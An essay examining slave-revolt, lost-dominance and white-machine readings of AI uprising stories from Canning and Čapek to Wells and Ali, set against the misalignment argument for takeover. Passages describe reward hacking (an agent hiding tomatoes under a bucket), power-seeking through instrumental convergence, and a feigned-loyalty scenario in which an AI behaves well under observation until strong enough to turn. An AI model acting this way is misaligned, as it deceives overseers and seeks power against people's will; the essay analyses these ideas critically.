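# Race and Gender in Stories of AI Uprising and Takeover

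## Takeover stories, misalignment and the three readings

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have told versions of it for over a century, often as a revolt of robots against their makers. Philosophers and computer scientists also discuss it as a real possibility, and AI companies and government institutes work to prevent it. Scholars of literature, media and race have asked what makes the idea powerful. Some read it as an expression of a slaveholder's fear of revolt, or of the fear among white people or men that they will lose their dominant position. Others have asked why the machines in these stories are so often white.

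The stories and the risk arguments do not look much alike. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the English version of a Czech play from the start of the 1920s, a factory sells artificial workers. When a visitor suggests that her town council "engaged" some of them, the manager corrects her: "Robots are bought and sold." Ten years later in the play, a robot named Radius refuses to work and tells her, "I don't want a master. I want to be master over others." The robots then kill every human being but one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), quotes an illustration by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Russell's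 machine is optimizing for a goal and has no grievance or wish to rule anybody.

Whether takeover stories are connected to concerns about misalignment is important outside literature departments too. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that people in AI policy often treat loss of control over AI as speculative and close to science fiction. If the concern is just an old fear of servants rebelling, they may be right. That depends on what the argument for the risk is and what scholars have shown about the stories.

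### The misalignment argument

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. It can have ordinary causes. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they reward a system for a stand-in. Thorstad repeats a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and the agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Training can also leave a system with a goal that happened to work in the training environment but fails elsewhere. In an environment with plenty of keys, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

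Writers define misalignment differently. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales define it as having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Under either definition, misalignment can be too trivial to worry anyone. Thorstad points out that a system that cared very slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify.

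The argument from misalignment to takeover needs something much larger, and runs roughly as follows. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with great power, and there will be strong incentives to build them. It is much harder to make such systems pursue what people want than to make them look good enough to deploy, so developers will deploy some that are misaligned. High intelligence would not correct this by itself if the orthogonality thesis is true, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system trying to prove theorems and one trying to cure cancer both do better with more computers, and neither achieves much once switched off.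 So some misaligned systems will seek power over people, and if that goes far enough, humanity will permanently lose control of its future.

Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out premise by premise, puts all this before 2070. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, describes instrumental convergence as the most common reason for expecting a misaligned system to disempower people, though it also cites arguments for expecting catastrophe that don't rely on it. The argument may well be wrong, but none of its steps requires a machine to be driven, as Radius is, by resentment of its makers, memories of its servitude or enjoyment of being in charge.

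### Three readings

Scholars who study these stories collectively sometimes use the term "imaginary" for the stock of images, stories and expectations that a group shares about a technology or its future. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba applies the term to both fiction and expectations of superintelligence. A takeover imaginary may be mainly about something other than computers. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues more generally that stories about AI are often also about other things, such as racism, colonialism and slavery.

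On the slave-revolt reading, the rebellious machine represents an enslaved worker, and the fear it arouses derives from slaveholders' fear of revolt. Kanta Dihal's chapter *Enslaved Minds* reads *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels in light of the long history of slave revolts. Dihal also takes seriously the idea that intelligent machines might be justified in rebelling, as human slaves were, so on her account these stories do more than evoke the master's fear.

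The lost-dominance reading focuses on the people being overthrown. A group that is used to ruling fears being ruled, and the machine represents that fear. In one version the group is white people, and the fear is related to what scholars call white crisis, the belief that white people's dominance or survival is under threat. In the other, the group is men.

The white-machine reading starts from how machines look and sound. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argue that robots, voice assistants, stock images and film characters are predominantly racialized as white. Racializing a machine means giving it features by which people sort it into a race, such as skin colour, voice or dialect. They explain the pattern using sociologist Joe Feagin's idea of a white racial frame, the stock of stereotypes, images, stories and emotions that ranks white people above other races. Within that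 frame, intelligence and power count as white attributes, so white audiences picture a machine clever enough to surpass them as white.

These readings are compatible, but they are separate claims that are sometimes in tension, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. A robot that stands for an enslaved Black worker differs from one that stands for a superior white man. Cave and Dihal recognise this difficulty in *Blade Runner*, where white actors play rebels who re-enact a slave revolt. They suggest that such casting marks the machines as worthy adversaries. That is plausible, but a reader could also take the casting as a sign that the film has moved some way from the subject of slavery.

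A reading of takeover stories can turn into a criticism of the risk debate through the idea of projection, which means attributing one's own motives to someone or something else. A critic who invokes projection suspects that people whose societies ruled by force expect any stronger being to do the same to them. Čapek wrote an early version of this idea. When the last man alive asks the robots why they destroyed mankind, Radius answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history."

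### Pattern, cause and justification

Critics of AI risk often treat three claims as one: that takeover stories contain one of these patterns, that the pattern causes people's fear of AI, and that the fear is therefore unfounded. Each claim could be true even if the next is false, as *R.U.R.* shows.

Anyone can check that the play contains a slave revolt by reading it. The robots are merchandise, and they refuse a master, organize across borders and issue a manifesto ordering the death of every man and woman. Showing that takeover stories in general have this shape would require a sample of stories that nobody chose for their fit, and a count that includes the ones that don't fit.

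Even if the stories follow this pattern, whether it makes anyone afraid of AI is a question about audiences, which rereading the play cannot answer. Showing that it does would require evidence that people who have absorbed such stories, or who hold particular anxieties about race or gender, fear a takeover more than otherwise similar people do, and that the stories or the anxieties are the reason. The pattern can appear without the fear. *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* (Mudede, 2024) describes "Clear", a 1983 track by the Detroit duo Cybotron, in which machines revolt, take over the world and erase everything human, and the track presents this as something to celebrate. Some people probably also fear a takeover without having absorbed the pattern, because they met the argument in a philosophy paper, but finding out how many would require studying audiences.

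Finally, suppose that *R.U.R.* and its descendants did cause most of the fear. A misaligned system would still be just as likely to seek power. Judging a claim true or false solely by its origin is the genetic fallacy. But origins can affect what a person is justified in believing. Someone who expects a takeover only because films are full of them should become less confident on learning that those films recycle slaveholders' fears.

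A critic who wants to show that the fear is unfounded has to challenge the argument's premises, as Thorstad does. He grants that power would help an agent reach many goals but denies that the agent would therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him reach many of his own goals, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Defenders of the argument need to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks the leading defences do not show this. Whether his objection succeeds does not depend on what Čapek had in mind or on the history of slavery.

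Grba's paper mixes the two kinds of criticism. He traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the ideology of the technology industry, and he calls many of its assertions unfounded. Those origins do little to support that verdict. Some of his other objections support it better, such as his complaint that Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, treats the possibility of superintelligence as obvious and never explains how it would emerge. Grba also presents Bostrom's scenario as an example of the assumption that any intelligent actor will tend to dominate, because natural selection shaped animals that way. If the argument needed that assumption, the charge of projection would be serious. But the statement of instrumental convergence that Thorstad quotes from a 2012 paper by Bostrom concerns which means would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goals, and it does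 not rely on evolution. Grba allows that in Russell's kind of scenario the machine's simplistic reasoning causes the trouble, without any "intrinsic will to power", so it is hard to see how such a scenario could be a projection of anyone's will to power.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Close reading can show that a particular work contains a pattern and how the pattern operates there, but not how common the pattern is or what audiences take from it. Cave and Dihal acknowledge this, calling their methods qualitative and quoting the scholar de la Peña, who writes that studying whiteness means working with evidence "more interpretive than tangible".

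Content analysis counts features across a defined sample under fixed rules. It can establish how common a pattern is, but its weak point is the sample. Cave and Dihal looked at the top results of two Google image searches. Those results are a useful indication of what a person searching in April 2020 would have seen, but they are far from a census of how people picture AI. Even a perfect census would not show how the pictures affect the people who see them.

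Experiments can establish causes, at least on a small scale. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, whose work Cave and Dihal report, adjusted the colour of a humanoid robot in photographs to match the skin tones of Black and white people, and most participants then assigned the robot the matching race. So people do racialize robots, but testing whether this has anything to do with takeover would require varying the machine's apparent race, or the story participants read beforehand, and then measuring how much they fear losing control to AI.

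Surveys can measure who fears an AI takeover, how much they fear it, and whether the fear correlates with race, gender, political attitudes or a taste for science fiction. They are much less useful for explaining why people are afraid. If white men turned out to worry about takeover more than everyone else, lost dominance would explain it, but so would a difference in who reads about AI risk or works with computers.

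Of these methods, only observing AI systems bears directly on whether the fear is justified, and it is easy to read too much into the observations in this debate, whichever side they support. The agent with the bucket on its head shows that systems do pursue goals nobody intended, but it was a simple agent with no route to power. On the other side, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research. It declined and gave sensible moral reasons, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with the real means to act.

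Language models also make it harder to separate the stories from the risk, because they learn from human writing, which includes many stories about robot uprisings. If a model behaved like a rebel partly because of those stories, they would be a cause of the danger as well as of the fear. The pattern in the fiction would then be a reason to take the risk seriously, although most critics who point out the pattern intend the opposite.

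## Robot uprisings read as slave revolts

Politicians and writers were comparing artificial beings with slaves a century before Čapek's play. Critics who read robot uprisings as slave revolts can cite texts from 1824 to 1982. Some of these texts support the reading better than others, and in two of the oldest the machines never rebel.

### Canning, Melville and Butler

On 16 March 1824 George Canning, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons how the government would improve the lives of enslaved people in the West Indies. In Trinidad it would ban the flogging of women, stop drivers from carrying whips into the fields and allow slaves to buy their freedom. Canning opposed both permanent slavery and immediate abolition, but said that if he had to choose between them he might prefer to leave things as they were. A slave, in his view, had the strength of a man but "the intellect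 only of a child". Freeing him suddenly, Canning argued, would produce something like the creature in "a recent romance", whose maker gives it the sinews of a giant but can't give it any sense of right and wrong. The romance was clearly Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, published in 1818.

Canning said in his speech that the reforms had not begun in Demerara because of the "unfortunate occurrences" there, meaning the slave revolt of 1823. He also listed St. Domingo, where slaves had overthrown their masters, among the warnings that he said should make Jamaica's planters cooperate. The speech is good evidence that a politician could use an artificial creature to stand for a slave and expect Parliament to understand. It is weaker evidence that fear of slaves made people afraid of artificial creatures, which is what critics usually want to show, because Canning did the reverse and used a monster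 to make people afraid of freed slaves.

Canning also left out the mistreatment that gives Shelley's creature a grievance. As the historian Stephen Mihm recounts in the Taipei Times (2023), Shelley's creature learns to speak, read poetry and understand human emotions, and he turns on his maker because people see only a monster. The omission suited Canning, a minister who accepted that slavery was evil but did not want to discuss whether slaves were right to fight it.

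Herman Melville applies the word "slave" to a machine in his 1855 story *The Bell-Tower*. Bannadonna, an engineer in Renaissance Italy, builds a colossal bell tower. While casting the great bell, he strikes a frightened workman dead, and the authorities overlook it. He then builds an automaton with manacled arms to strike the hours. According to local rumour, it was a trial model for a far more capable labourer called Talus, "iron slave to Bannadonna, and, through him, to man". At the appointed hour, the automaton slides along its track, swings at the bell and hits Bannadonna in the head, killing him while he is absorbed in retouching a figure on the bell.

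The manacles strongly suggest that slavery has something to do with the story. Melville also calls the planned labourer a Helot, after the people the Spartans held in bondage. Some printings carry an epigraph that compares man's harnessed powers to "negroes" who, "while serving, plot revenge". Later in 1855 Melville published *Benito Cereno*, about a slave ship whose captives have seized control, and he afterwards put both stories in one collection. According to an encyclopedia article on *Benito Cereno*, he renamed the ship the *San Dominick* partly to bring a violent slave revolt to mind.

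Yet Bannadonna's automaton does not plot against him. In Melville's summary, "the blind slave obeyed its blinder lord; but, in obedience, slew him". Klaus Benesch (1997), in *Technology Writ Large*, reads the story as being about mechanization, clock time and their effects on an artist. He notes that the apparatus does not malfunction, and that Bannadonna dies because he interferes with a process he started himself. Wendy Nielsen agrees that the iron slave is central but thinks it stands for the white artist and his troubles, so the story disguises the horrors of American slavery instead of confronting them. Her objection is the stronger one against the slave-revolt reading, because it means that a text can contain manacles and the word "slave" without being about enslaved people. As a story about machines, it is closer to Stuart Russell's cancer cure than to a revolt, because the machine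 does what its maker set it to do, and he had not thought through what that would involve.

Samuel Butler's version also has slaves, but they are human. In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler argues that people are building their own successors as the dominant species. They keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines evolve through their usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection. He writes of the machines that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them". Butler's machines have no ambition or resentment. He thinks they will probably treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

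Butler ends by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately, and adds that if they can't, their servitude has already begun. He was at least half joking, but he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). A 1930s newspaper column in the Papers Past archive quotes a passage doubting that it will ever be safe to trust "the moral sense of any machine". Canning had the same worry, but this passage is about an actual machine. In Butler's letter, though, nobody rises against a master. People lose their position because they come to depend on useful machines, which never have to attack them.

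### *R.U.R.*, Asimov and *Blade Runner*

Čapek's play fits the reading much better. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for forced labour, and an article in The Conversation (2018) describes the play's robots as "consciously stylised as slaves". Besides the buying and selling, several scenes make most sense as being about slavery. Helena visits on behalf of a league that wants to liberate the robots. The managers tell her that a robot will sometimes throw down its work and gnash its teeth. They consider this a mechanical fault and send the robot to the stamping-mill, but she thinks it is a sign of a soul. Later, during a revolt, the general manager plans to build robots of a different colour and language in each country, so that they will hate one another and never unite again.

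The robots' bodies do not mark them as property either. They are made of artificial living matter, and a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* likens them to the replicants of *Blade Runner*. Helena can't tell robots from humans until someone tells her, and the review points out that she mistakes the factory's scientists for robots.

Isaac Asimov disliked plots of this kind, and according to Mihm he coined the derisive name "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that our creations will replace or destroy us. The robots in his stories obey three laws. A robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Critics, including Isiah Lavender III, have compared these laws to slave codes, the statutes slaveholding societies used to enforce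 obedience. The order of priorities fits the comparison, because the laws put human safety first, obedience second, and the survival of the robot, an expensive piece of property, last.

Some of the evidence for this reading comes from Asimov's own stories. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated physicist tells a robot with a weakened First Law to get lost, and it hides among sixty-two identical robots. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that robots are superior to people and would naturally resent human control: "What makes him slavish, then? Only the First Law!" In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot offers his savings in return for his freedom, as slaves in Trinidad could under Canning's plan. *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution*, an essay on the culture blog Everything Is Horrible, finds a gentler version of the pattern in "Robbie" (1940). It compares the story's robot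 nursemaid with the loyal Mammy, a stereotype that *Gone With the Wind* had just made popular again.

Unlike slave codes, which threatened punishment because slaves could and often did disobey, Asimov's laws make disobedience nearly impossible. Asimov defended them as ordinary safety features, like the hilt on a knife, and that seems right for a machine with no wishes of its own. But if a robot has wishes for the laws to suppress, as it plainly does in "Little Lost Robot," they restrain it as a slave is restrained.

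*Blade Runner* (1982) makes the parallel with slavery most explicit. Its opening text says that people used replicants, artificial humans, as slave labour on other planets, and that after a mutiny the police began killing any who came to Earth. The essay on Everything Is Horrible calls the film's hero a "policeman/slave catcher". Near the end, as the policeman hangs from a roof, Roy Batty, who leads the escaped replicants, tells him that living in fear is "what it is to be a slave". A white actor plays Batty, which is a separate puzzle that has more to do with how films portray intelligence.

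### What critics make of the texts

Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020) uses stories like these to argue that a machine with mental faculties might be as justified in revolting as a slave. People have always dreamed of a life of ease, she writes, and those who achieved it did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Machines have since taken over the worst of the manual labour, and AI is starting to take over cognitive labour. In her view, giving a machine muscle power raises no great ethical problem, but giving it mental faculties does. She concludes that stories of robot uprisings give people a new way to think about the enslavement of human beings.

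The most disputable step is from doing cognitive labour to having a mind that people can wrong. A chess program does work that used to require thought, but hardly anybody believes that its owner has enslaved it. Novelists and film-makers can settle this by giving their machines feelings. In *R.U.R.*, a scientist alters the robots at Helena's urging, and they begin to resent people. The replicants in *Blade Runner* develop emotions and want to live longer than the four years their makers allow them. In Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels, the most recent of Dihal's three cases, the goddess Athena founds Plato's ideal city and brings in robots from the future to do the heavy work. Sokrates questions the robots and finds that they can answer, and the citizens must ask whether they have been keeping slaves.

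The argument is that if a machine has the right kind of mind, its revolt might be just. It doesn't depend on the claim that people fear AI because slaveholders feared revolt.

Other scholars make a more historical case. Louis Chude-Sokei argues in *The Sound of Culture* (2015) that Western ideas about machines and about Black people developed together, each supplying terms for the other. Gregory Jerome Hampton states his thesis in the subtitle of *Imagining Slaves and Robots* (2015), "Reinventing Yesterday's Slave with Tomorrow's Robot". Dustin Abnet's *The American Robot* (2020) is a cultural history of the robot in the United States, where its association with slavery was sometimes explicit. The Conversation quotes a 1950s advertisement that reminded readers that Lincoln had freed the slaves in 1863 and promised that "by 1965, slavery will be back!", with robots as the slaves. The advertisement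 is unusually good evidence of the association because it needs no interpretation. But it documents a wish for slaves, and the copywriter evidently didn't expect it to remind anyone of revolts.

Charles Mudede comes closest to a claim about what causes the fear. His essay in The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, attributes the uprising plot's continuing hold on audiences to American slavery and class struggle. He points out that slaves in the Americas were financial assets that could think, talk, walk and work. When France recognized Haiti's independence in 1825, it made the Haitians promise 150 million gold francs to compensate the slaveowners for their lost property. The replicants in *Blade Runner* are also property that somebody paid for. Mudede writes that "Blacks from Africa were the first robots", and that audiences imagine their own machines might do what the people of Haiti did to their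 owners. He calls this comparison wrongheaded because it comes from an economic system in which people deal with one another through commodities.

Mudede's account of the property relation is persuasive, and it explains why thinking machines and slaves have such similar roles in stories. His causal claim is much weaker. He offers no evidence about audiences, and his later essay on the days of slavery makes the claim harder to support, because in it he complains that film robots have forgotten slavery. He compares Batty's dying speech in *Blade Runner*, about memories that will be lost, with the words of the slave in Voltaire's *Candide* who has lost a hand to the sugar mill and a leg for running away: "This is the price at which you eat sugar in Europe." Film robots, he argues, want a soul or a self when they ought to have a political grievance. He exaggerates in the case of *Blade Runner*,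 which uses "slave" in its opening text and again in Batty's dialogue. But if he is right about films in general, critics can't simply infer a memory of Haiti from what the films show.

Mudede also thinks that these films leave out the machines people have most reason to fear. In nearly all of them, the dangerous robots are domestic servants or weapons, not machines that employers buy to cut their wage bill. The only exception he allows is Alex Rivera's *Sleep Dealer* (2008). In *The Stranger*, he treats the fear of losing one's job to a machine as a second source of anxiety, and a realistic one, unlike the fear of self-aware appliances. This makes his position more complicated and more plausible than the claim that "the fear of AI is the fear of Haiti".

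### The master's side and the slave's

The moral of an uprising story depends on whose side the storyteller takes. One of Mudede's examples is "Computer Age (Push the Button)", a 1984 track by the Brooklyn group Newcleus. Machines that used to do the chores now want their owners' souls, and the only remedy is to push the button. Told from the owners' side, the revolt is a failure of control, and the lesson is to keep the machines stupid, build in obedience, or stay close to the off switch. Canning's policy of gradual emancipation also took the owners' side, despite its humane language, since he wanted slaves to become free only at a pace that was safe for their owners. In H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the shoggoths are manufactured slaves, and the narrator likewise gives nearly all his sympathy to their makers.

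From the slave's point of view, the masters did wrong before the revolt began, more control would only make that wrong worse, and they had no right to the power they lose. Cybotron's "Clear" takes this view without reservation and treats the machines' victory as good news. Most of the well-known works move between the slave's view and the master's. The audience of *R.U.R.* spends the siege indoors with the managers, whom Čapek makes likeable, but in the last act the only characters with a future are two robots who have fallen in love. In *Blade Runner*, the replicant Roy Batty murders several people and then saves the policeman who came to kill him.

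The two sides share more than they seem to. According to the article in The Conversation, people expect an intelligent servant to rebel because they regard servitude as incompatible with having a mind. A slaveholder who fears a revolt already suspects that his slaves want what he would want in their place. Butler's contented machines and Melville's clockwork have no suppressed wishes that people could recognise, so they frighten people for other reasons.

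A critic who takes the slave's side can also see slaves where there are none. Mudede admires the computer in *Eagle Eye* (2008), which the US military has programmed to put the safety of Americans first. It calculates that the president's policies are the greatest threat to them and sets out to kill him. Mudede regards it as dangerous only to people in power. But the computer isn't oppressed and doesn't want to be free. It pursues the goal its makers gave it in a way they never intended, so someone worried about misalignment could use the film as an illustration almost unchanged.

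### Other sources for the same plot

If the uprising plot comes from slavery, slavery should explain it better than the alternatives do. For *R.U.R.*, the main alternative is industrial labour and revolution. Čapek wrote the play just after the First World War and the Russian Revolution. Ozan Ekin Derin reads its characters as representing the political and class positions of the time, and finds parallels in it with transhumanism, new forms of Luddism and socialism. Details of the plot support the labour reading. Human workers riot against the robots that have replaced them, and governments arm the robots to put the riots down. The robots address their manifesto to the robots of the world, much as Marx and Engels addressed the workers. They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. They also have orders to save the factories, railways and mines and then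 go back to work, whereas the rebels of 1791 in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, burned the sugar plantations.

*Robota* was the unpaid labour that serfs in Bohemia owed their lords, which is a form of bondage but not the racial slavery of the Americas. Čapek's play still depicts slavery, because its robots, unlike factory workers, are sold and cannot quit. He could have had serfs, proletarians and slaves in mind at once. "The robots are slaves" is therefore a safer claim than "the robots stand for Black slaves". American audiences may have seen the robots as Black slaves, but showing that they did would require evidence from American reviews, productions and imitations of the play.

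Mihm quotes Čapek's own explanation of *R.U.R.* as "a transformation of the golem legend into modern form", with factory production in place of magic. A golem is a clay figure brought to life by mystical incantations. In most folk tales it serves people, but Mihm describes versions circulating in early nineteenth-century Prague in which it is disobedient and destructive. Čapek's account of his sources isn't conclusive, but it deserves considerable weight because it gives him a local model, unrelated to Haiti, for the servant that turns on people.

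Several of the older tales have no rebel in them. In Goethe's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. The Conversation describes sixteenth-century magicians who believed that an error in the special language they used to summon spirits could leave the spirits uncontrollable, with fatal results. Both examples involve a fear of getting an instruction wrong. *The Bell-Tower* belongs with them, despite its manacles, and so does Russell's machine. The slave-revolt reading explains little about these stories, although they are the ones that most resemble the argument about misalignment.

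Mihm adds an origin for these stories that doesn't involve slavery. After Darwin showed that humans evolved, people could imagine something superior replacing them, and Butler wrote his letter four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In the late 1880s the British novelist Reginald Colebrooke Reade described a railway locomotive that becomes sentient and enlists all other machines in a war that nearly wipes out humanity. Mihm's account explains very well why the successors in these stories are machines and why they are superior, but it doesn't explain their anger as well.

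Critics who favour the slavery reading can reply that most of the older creations are servants too. The god Hephaestus has golden handmaids, and Aristotle remarks in the *Politics* that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. *AI Narratives* (2020), edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon, includes a chapter by Kevin LaGrandeur on artificial slaves in the Renaissance. This reply is fair, but it widens the thesis from slave revolts to servitude in general. The association between artificial beings and servitude is at least as old as Aristotle, so the revolts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries can't have created it, though they may have made it more frightening and given it a racial meaning.

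### A revolt and a takeover compared

The resemblance is easier to judge by comparing a real revolt with the danger that people worried about misalignment describe. The revolution in Saint-Domingue is the obvious choice because Canning and Mudede both had it in mind.

| Feature | Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | *R.U.R.* | Takeover by a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Bondage, forced labour and violence | Servitude under people the robots think inferior | None needed |
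| Dependence of the masters | Planters lived off slave labour | People have stopped working and stopped having children | Likely, if people hand over work they can no longer do themselves |
| Feigned loyalty | Trusted slaves planned the rising in secret | Little; Radius refuses to work and says why | Possible, if a system gains by behaving well under observation |
| Aim | Freedom, and later independence | Mastery and extermination | Whatever goal training produced, with power as a means |

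Dependence is the closest match. It is also the feature Butler described best, and the only slaves in his account are the people who tend the machines. Dependence can be mutual. Butler expected machines to look after people because the machines would need them, and the robots of *R.U.R.* realize they need people only after killing everyone who knew how to make more robots. A real system would presumably also need people for some time, to run power stations and make chips.

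Feigned loyalty appears in accounts of both slave revolts and AI takeovers. In *Benito Cereno*, an American captain boards a Spanish ship and admires the devotion of Babo, the Black servant who never leaves the Spanish captain's side. Babo is leading a revolt that has already succeeded, and he stays close to keep his prisoner from revealing it. The deception works because the American can't imagine a slave being capable of it. Nick Bostrom describes a similar possibility in *Superintelligence*, where a weak AI behaves well and turns on people only once it is strong enough. The similarity seems to come from the situation, since anyone who is weaker than an opponent and would be punished or altered for having the wrong aims has reason to hide them. This applies to spies, prisoners and disloyal generals as much as to slaves, so the similarity is poor evidence that Bostrom's scenario descends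 from slaveholders' fears.

A slave revolt and an AI takeover would differ almost completely in grievance and aim. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rose because of what their owners did to them, and they wanted it to stop. Slave revolts could be deadly. Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia killed at least 51 white people in 1831, and in 1804 Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the French who remained. But Dessalines's order followed thirteen years of war and a French attempt to restore slavery. France also survived its defeat and later demanded compensation from Haiti. A misaligned system would have no injury to avenge, so its makers could not avert the danger by treating it justly, and a defeated humanity would have no other country to retreat to.

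Of all the descriptions in this history, Canning's fits such a system best. He described a being with great strength, no perception of right and wrong, and a maker who finds out too late. But he was talking about enslaved people, and he was wrong about them. They had a moral sense and excellent reasons to rebel, which anyone could have learned by asking them. His mistake is a good reason to be suspicious when somebody applies the same description to a new kind of being, though it doesn't show that the description is false this time.

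## Takeover read as the loss of white and colonial rule

Colonial invasion is a better model than slave revolt for a takeover by a machine with no grievance, because colonizers mostly attacked people who had never harmed them, and did so for land, labour or gold. Several critics therefore trace the fear of AI takeover to empire. They argue variously that white people in rich countries dread a superior machine because their own societies conquered people who had weaker weapons, or because they already feel they are losing their supremacy.

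### Martians and Tasmanians

In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians land in Surrey, defeat the British army with heat rays and poisonous smoke, and feed on human blood. Scholars call this kind of plot reverse colonization, because outsiders invade and rule a people that has colonized others. The Martians come because their planet is cooling and Earth is warm and full of life. They regard its inhabitants as inferior animals but bear them no ill will. Before the fighting starts, the narrator asks readers not to judge the invaders too harshly. He cites humans' destruction of the bison and the dodo, and then of the Tasmanians, who "in spite of their human likeness, were entirely swept out of existence" by European immigrants within fifty years. He asks whether humans are such "apostles of mercy" that they can complain about the Martians.

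In *The War of the Worlds*, Wells himself compares the Martian invasion to the European war on Aboriginal Tasmanians. This is the best textual evidence that a Western author imagined defeat by a superior intelligence with colonial history in mind. Wells wrote that the Tasmanians were wiped out, but they survived and have descendants today. His narrator deplores the killing but still calls the victims an inferior race.

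Wells's Martians are living creatures, but they resemble a misaligned machine more than Čapek's robots do. They are nearly all brain and do their work through machines. The narrator suspects that they descend from beings like us, and he reasons that a brain without a body would become "a mere selfish intelligence, without any of the emotional substratum of the human being". In one novel, Wells started with the colonization of Tasmania and arrived at a powerful intelligence that doesn't care about people, but later writers on AI didn't necessarily reach that idea the same way.

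Kurd Lasswitz's German novel *Two Planets* (1897) is gentler than Wells's story, which drew on the violence of colonial conquest. Lasswitz's Martians are more civilized than people, and they place Europe under a protectorate in order to educate it, the same excuse colonizers gave for their own rule.

John Rieder argues in *Colonialism and the Emergence of Science Fiction* (2008) that early science fiction keeps referring to colonial history in displaced form. According to Danny Reviews, a book-review site, his chapter on catastrophe covers Wells and George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), in which a foreign army conquers Britain. Chesney's story is hard to fit into an account that explains invasion stories by colonial guilt. Its invaders speak German, and it was published just after Prussia had defeated France, so its readers had a European reason to fear invasion. Rieder's chapter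 on artificial humans centres on *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, another Wells novel, whose title character surgically reshapes animals into something like people and rules over them. Rieder's causal claim about how the genre formed is plausible, but it would take much more evidence to show that colonial history explains why somebody worries about AI today.

Role reversal can also flatter the people it is supposed to shame. The Hooded Utilitarian, a culture blog, notes that readers can take Wells's novel as a satire of colonialism, a self-serving story, or both. David Higgins's *Reverse Colonization* (2021) is mainly about the self-serving use. According to its publisher, University of Iowa Press, the book argues that some of these stories are thoughtful, but that the fantasy of being colonized has also helped anti-feminists, white supremacists and other reactionaries portray white men as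 righteous victims. Oprea's review of the book quotes Higgins as saying that such stories "embody an ambivalent dual potential".

*The Matrix* (1999) shows how a machine takeover can serve this purpose. Machines have conquered humanity and farm people for energy, and the hero learns the truth by swallowing a red pill. Online anti-feminists now say they have "taken the red pill" when they decide that society oppresses men. They took language for their grievance from the film, and people can use it without fearing computers.

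Higgins therefore claims that the stories influenced politics, whereas a critic of AI risk usually has to argue that racial anxiety causes fear of machines. *Review of Reverse Colonization* (Brett, 2023) describes the book as textual analysis, so the book can't show how many reactionaries got their grievance from the stories.

### White crisis and the end of the world

Higgins writes about white men who feel conquered. Syed Mustafa Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, argues that talk of AI destroying humanity is itself a response to white people's loss of power. Ali, who works on race and computing at the Open University, starts from what the religion scholar Robert Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI. This is a genre of popular science books whose authors promise that intelligent machines will create a paradise, and that people will eventually have to upload their minds into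 machines to survive. Ali complains that Geraci almost never mentions race. He also brings in existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Since Columbus's first voyage in 1492, Europeans and their descendants have dominated a single world order, which Ali calls "The World". Formal decolonization did not end their dominance.
2. When non-white people contest that dominance, many white people feel anxious and threatened. Ali calls this situation white crisis. He finds it in Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), and again in Donald Trump's first election and Brexit.
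3. European Christians have long associated their enemies with the end of the world. The twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Fiore cast Saladin as an Antichrist, and Columbus, who shared Joachim's outlook, wanted to free Jerusalem from the infidels.
4. Apocalyptic AI continues this tradition in secular form, and the people who promote it are overwhelmingly white, Western and male.
5. When excluded people claim recognition as human, the dominant group moves the boundary. A hierarchy of human over subhuman becomes one of transhuman over human, with white people still on top. Ali calls this repeated revision "algorithmic racism", using the algorithm as a metaphor.
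6. Apocalyptic AI, and the talk of existential risk that accompanies it, is therefore a strategy for maintaining white dominance.

Ali asks readers to connect the end of the world in these predictions with the end of what he calls "The World," the order in which white people rule.

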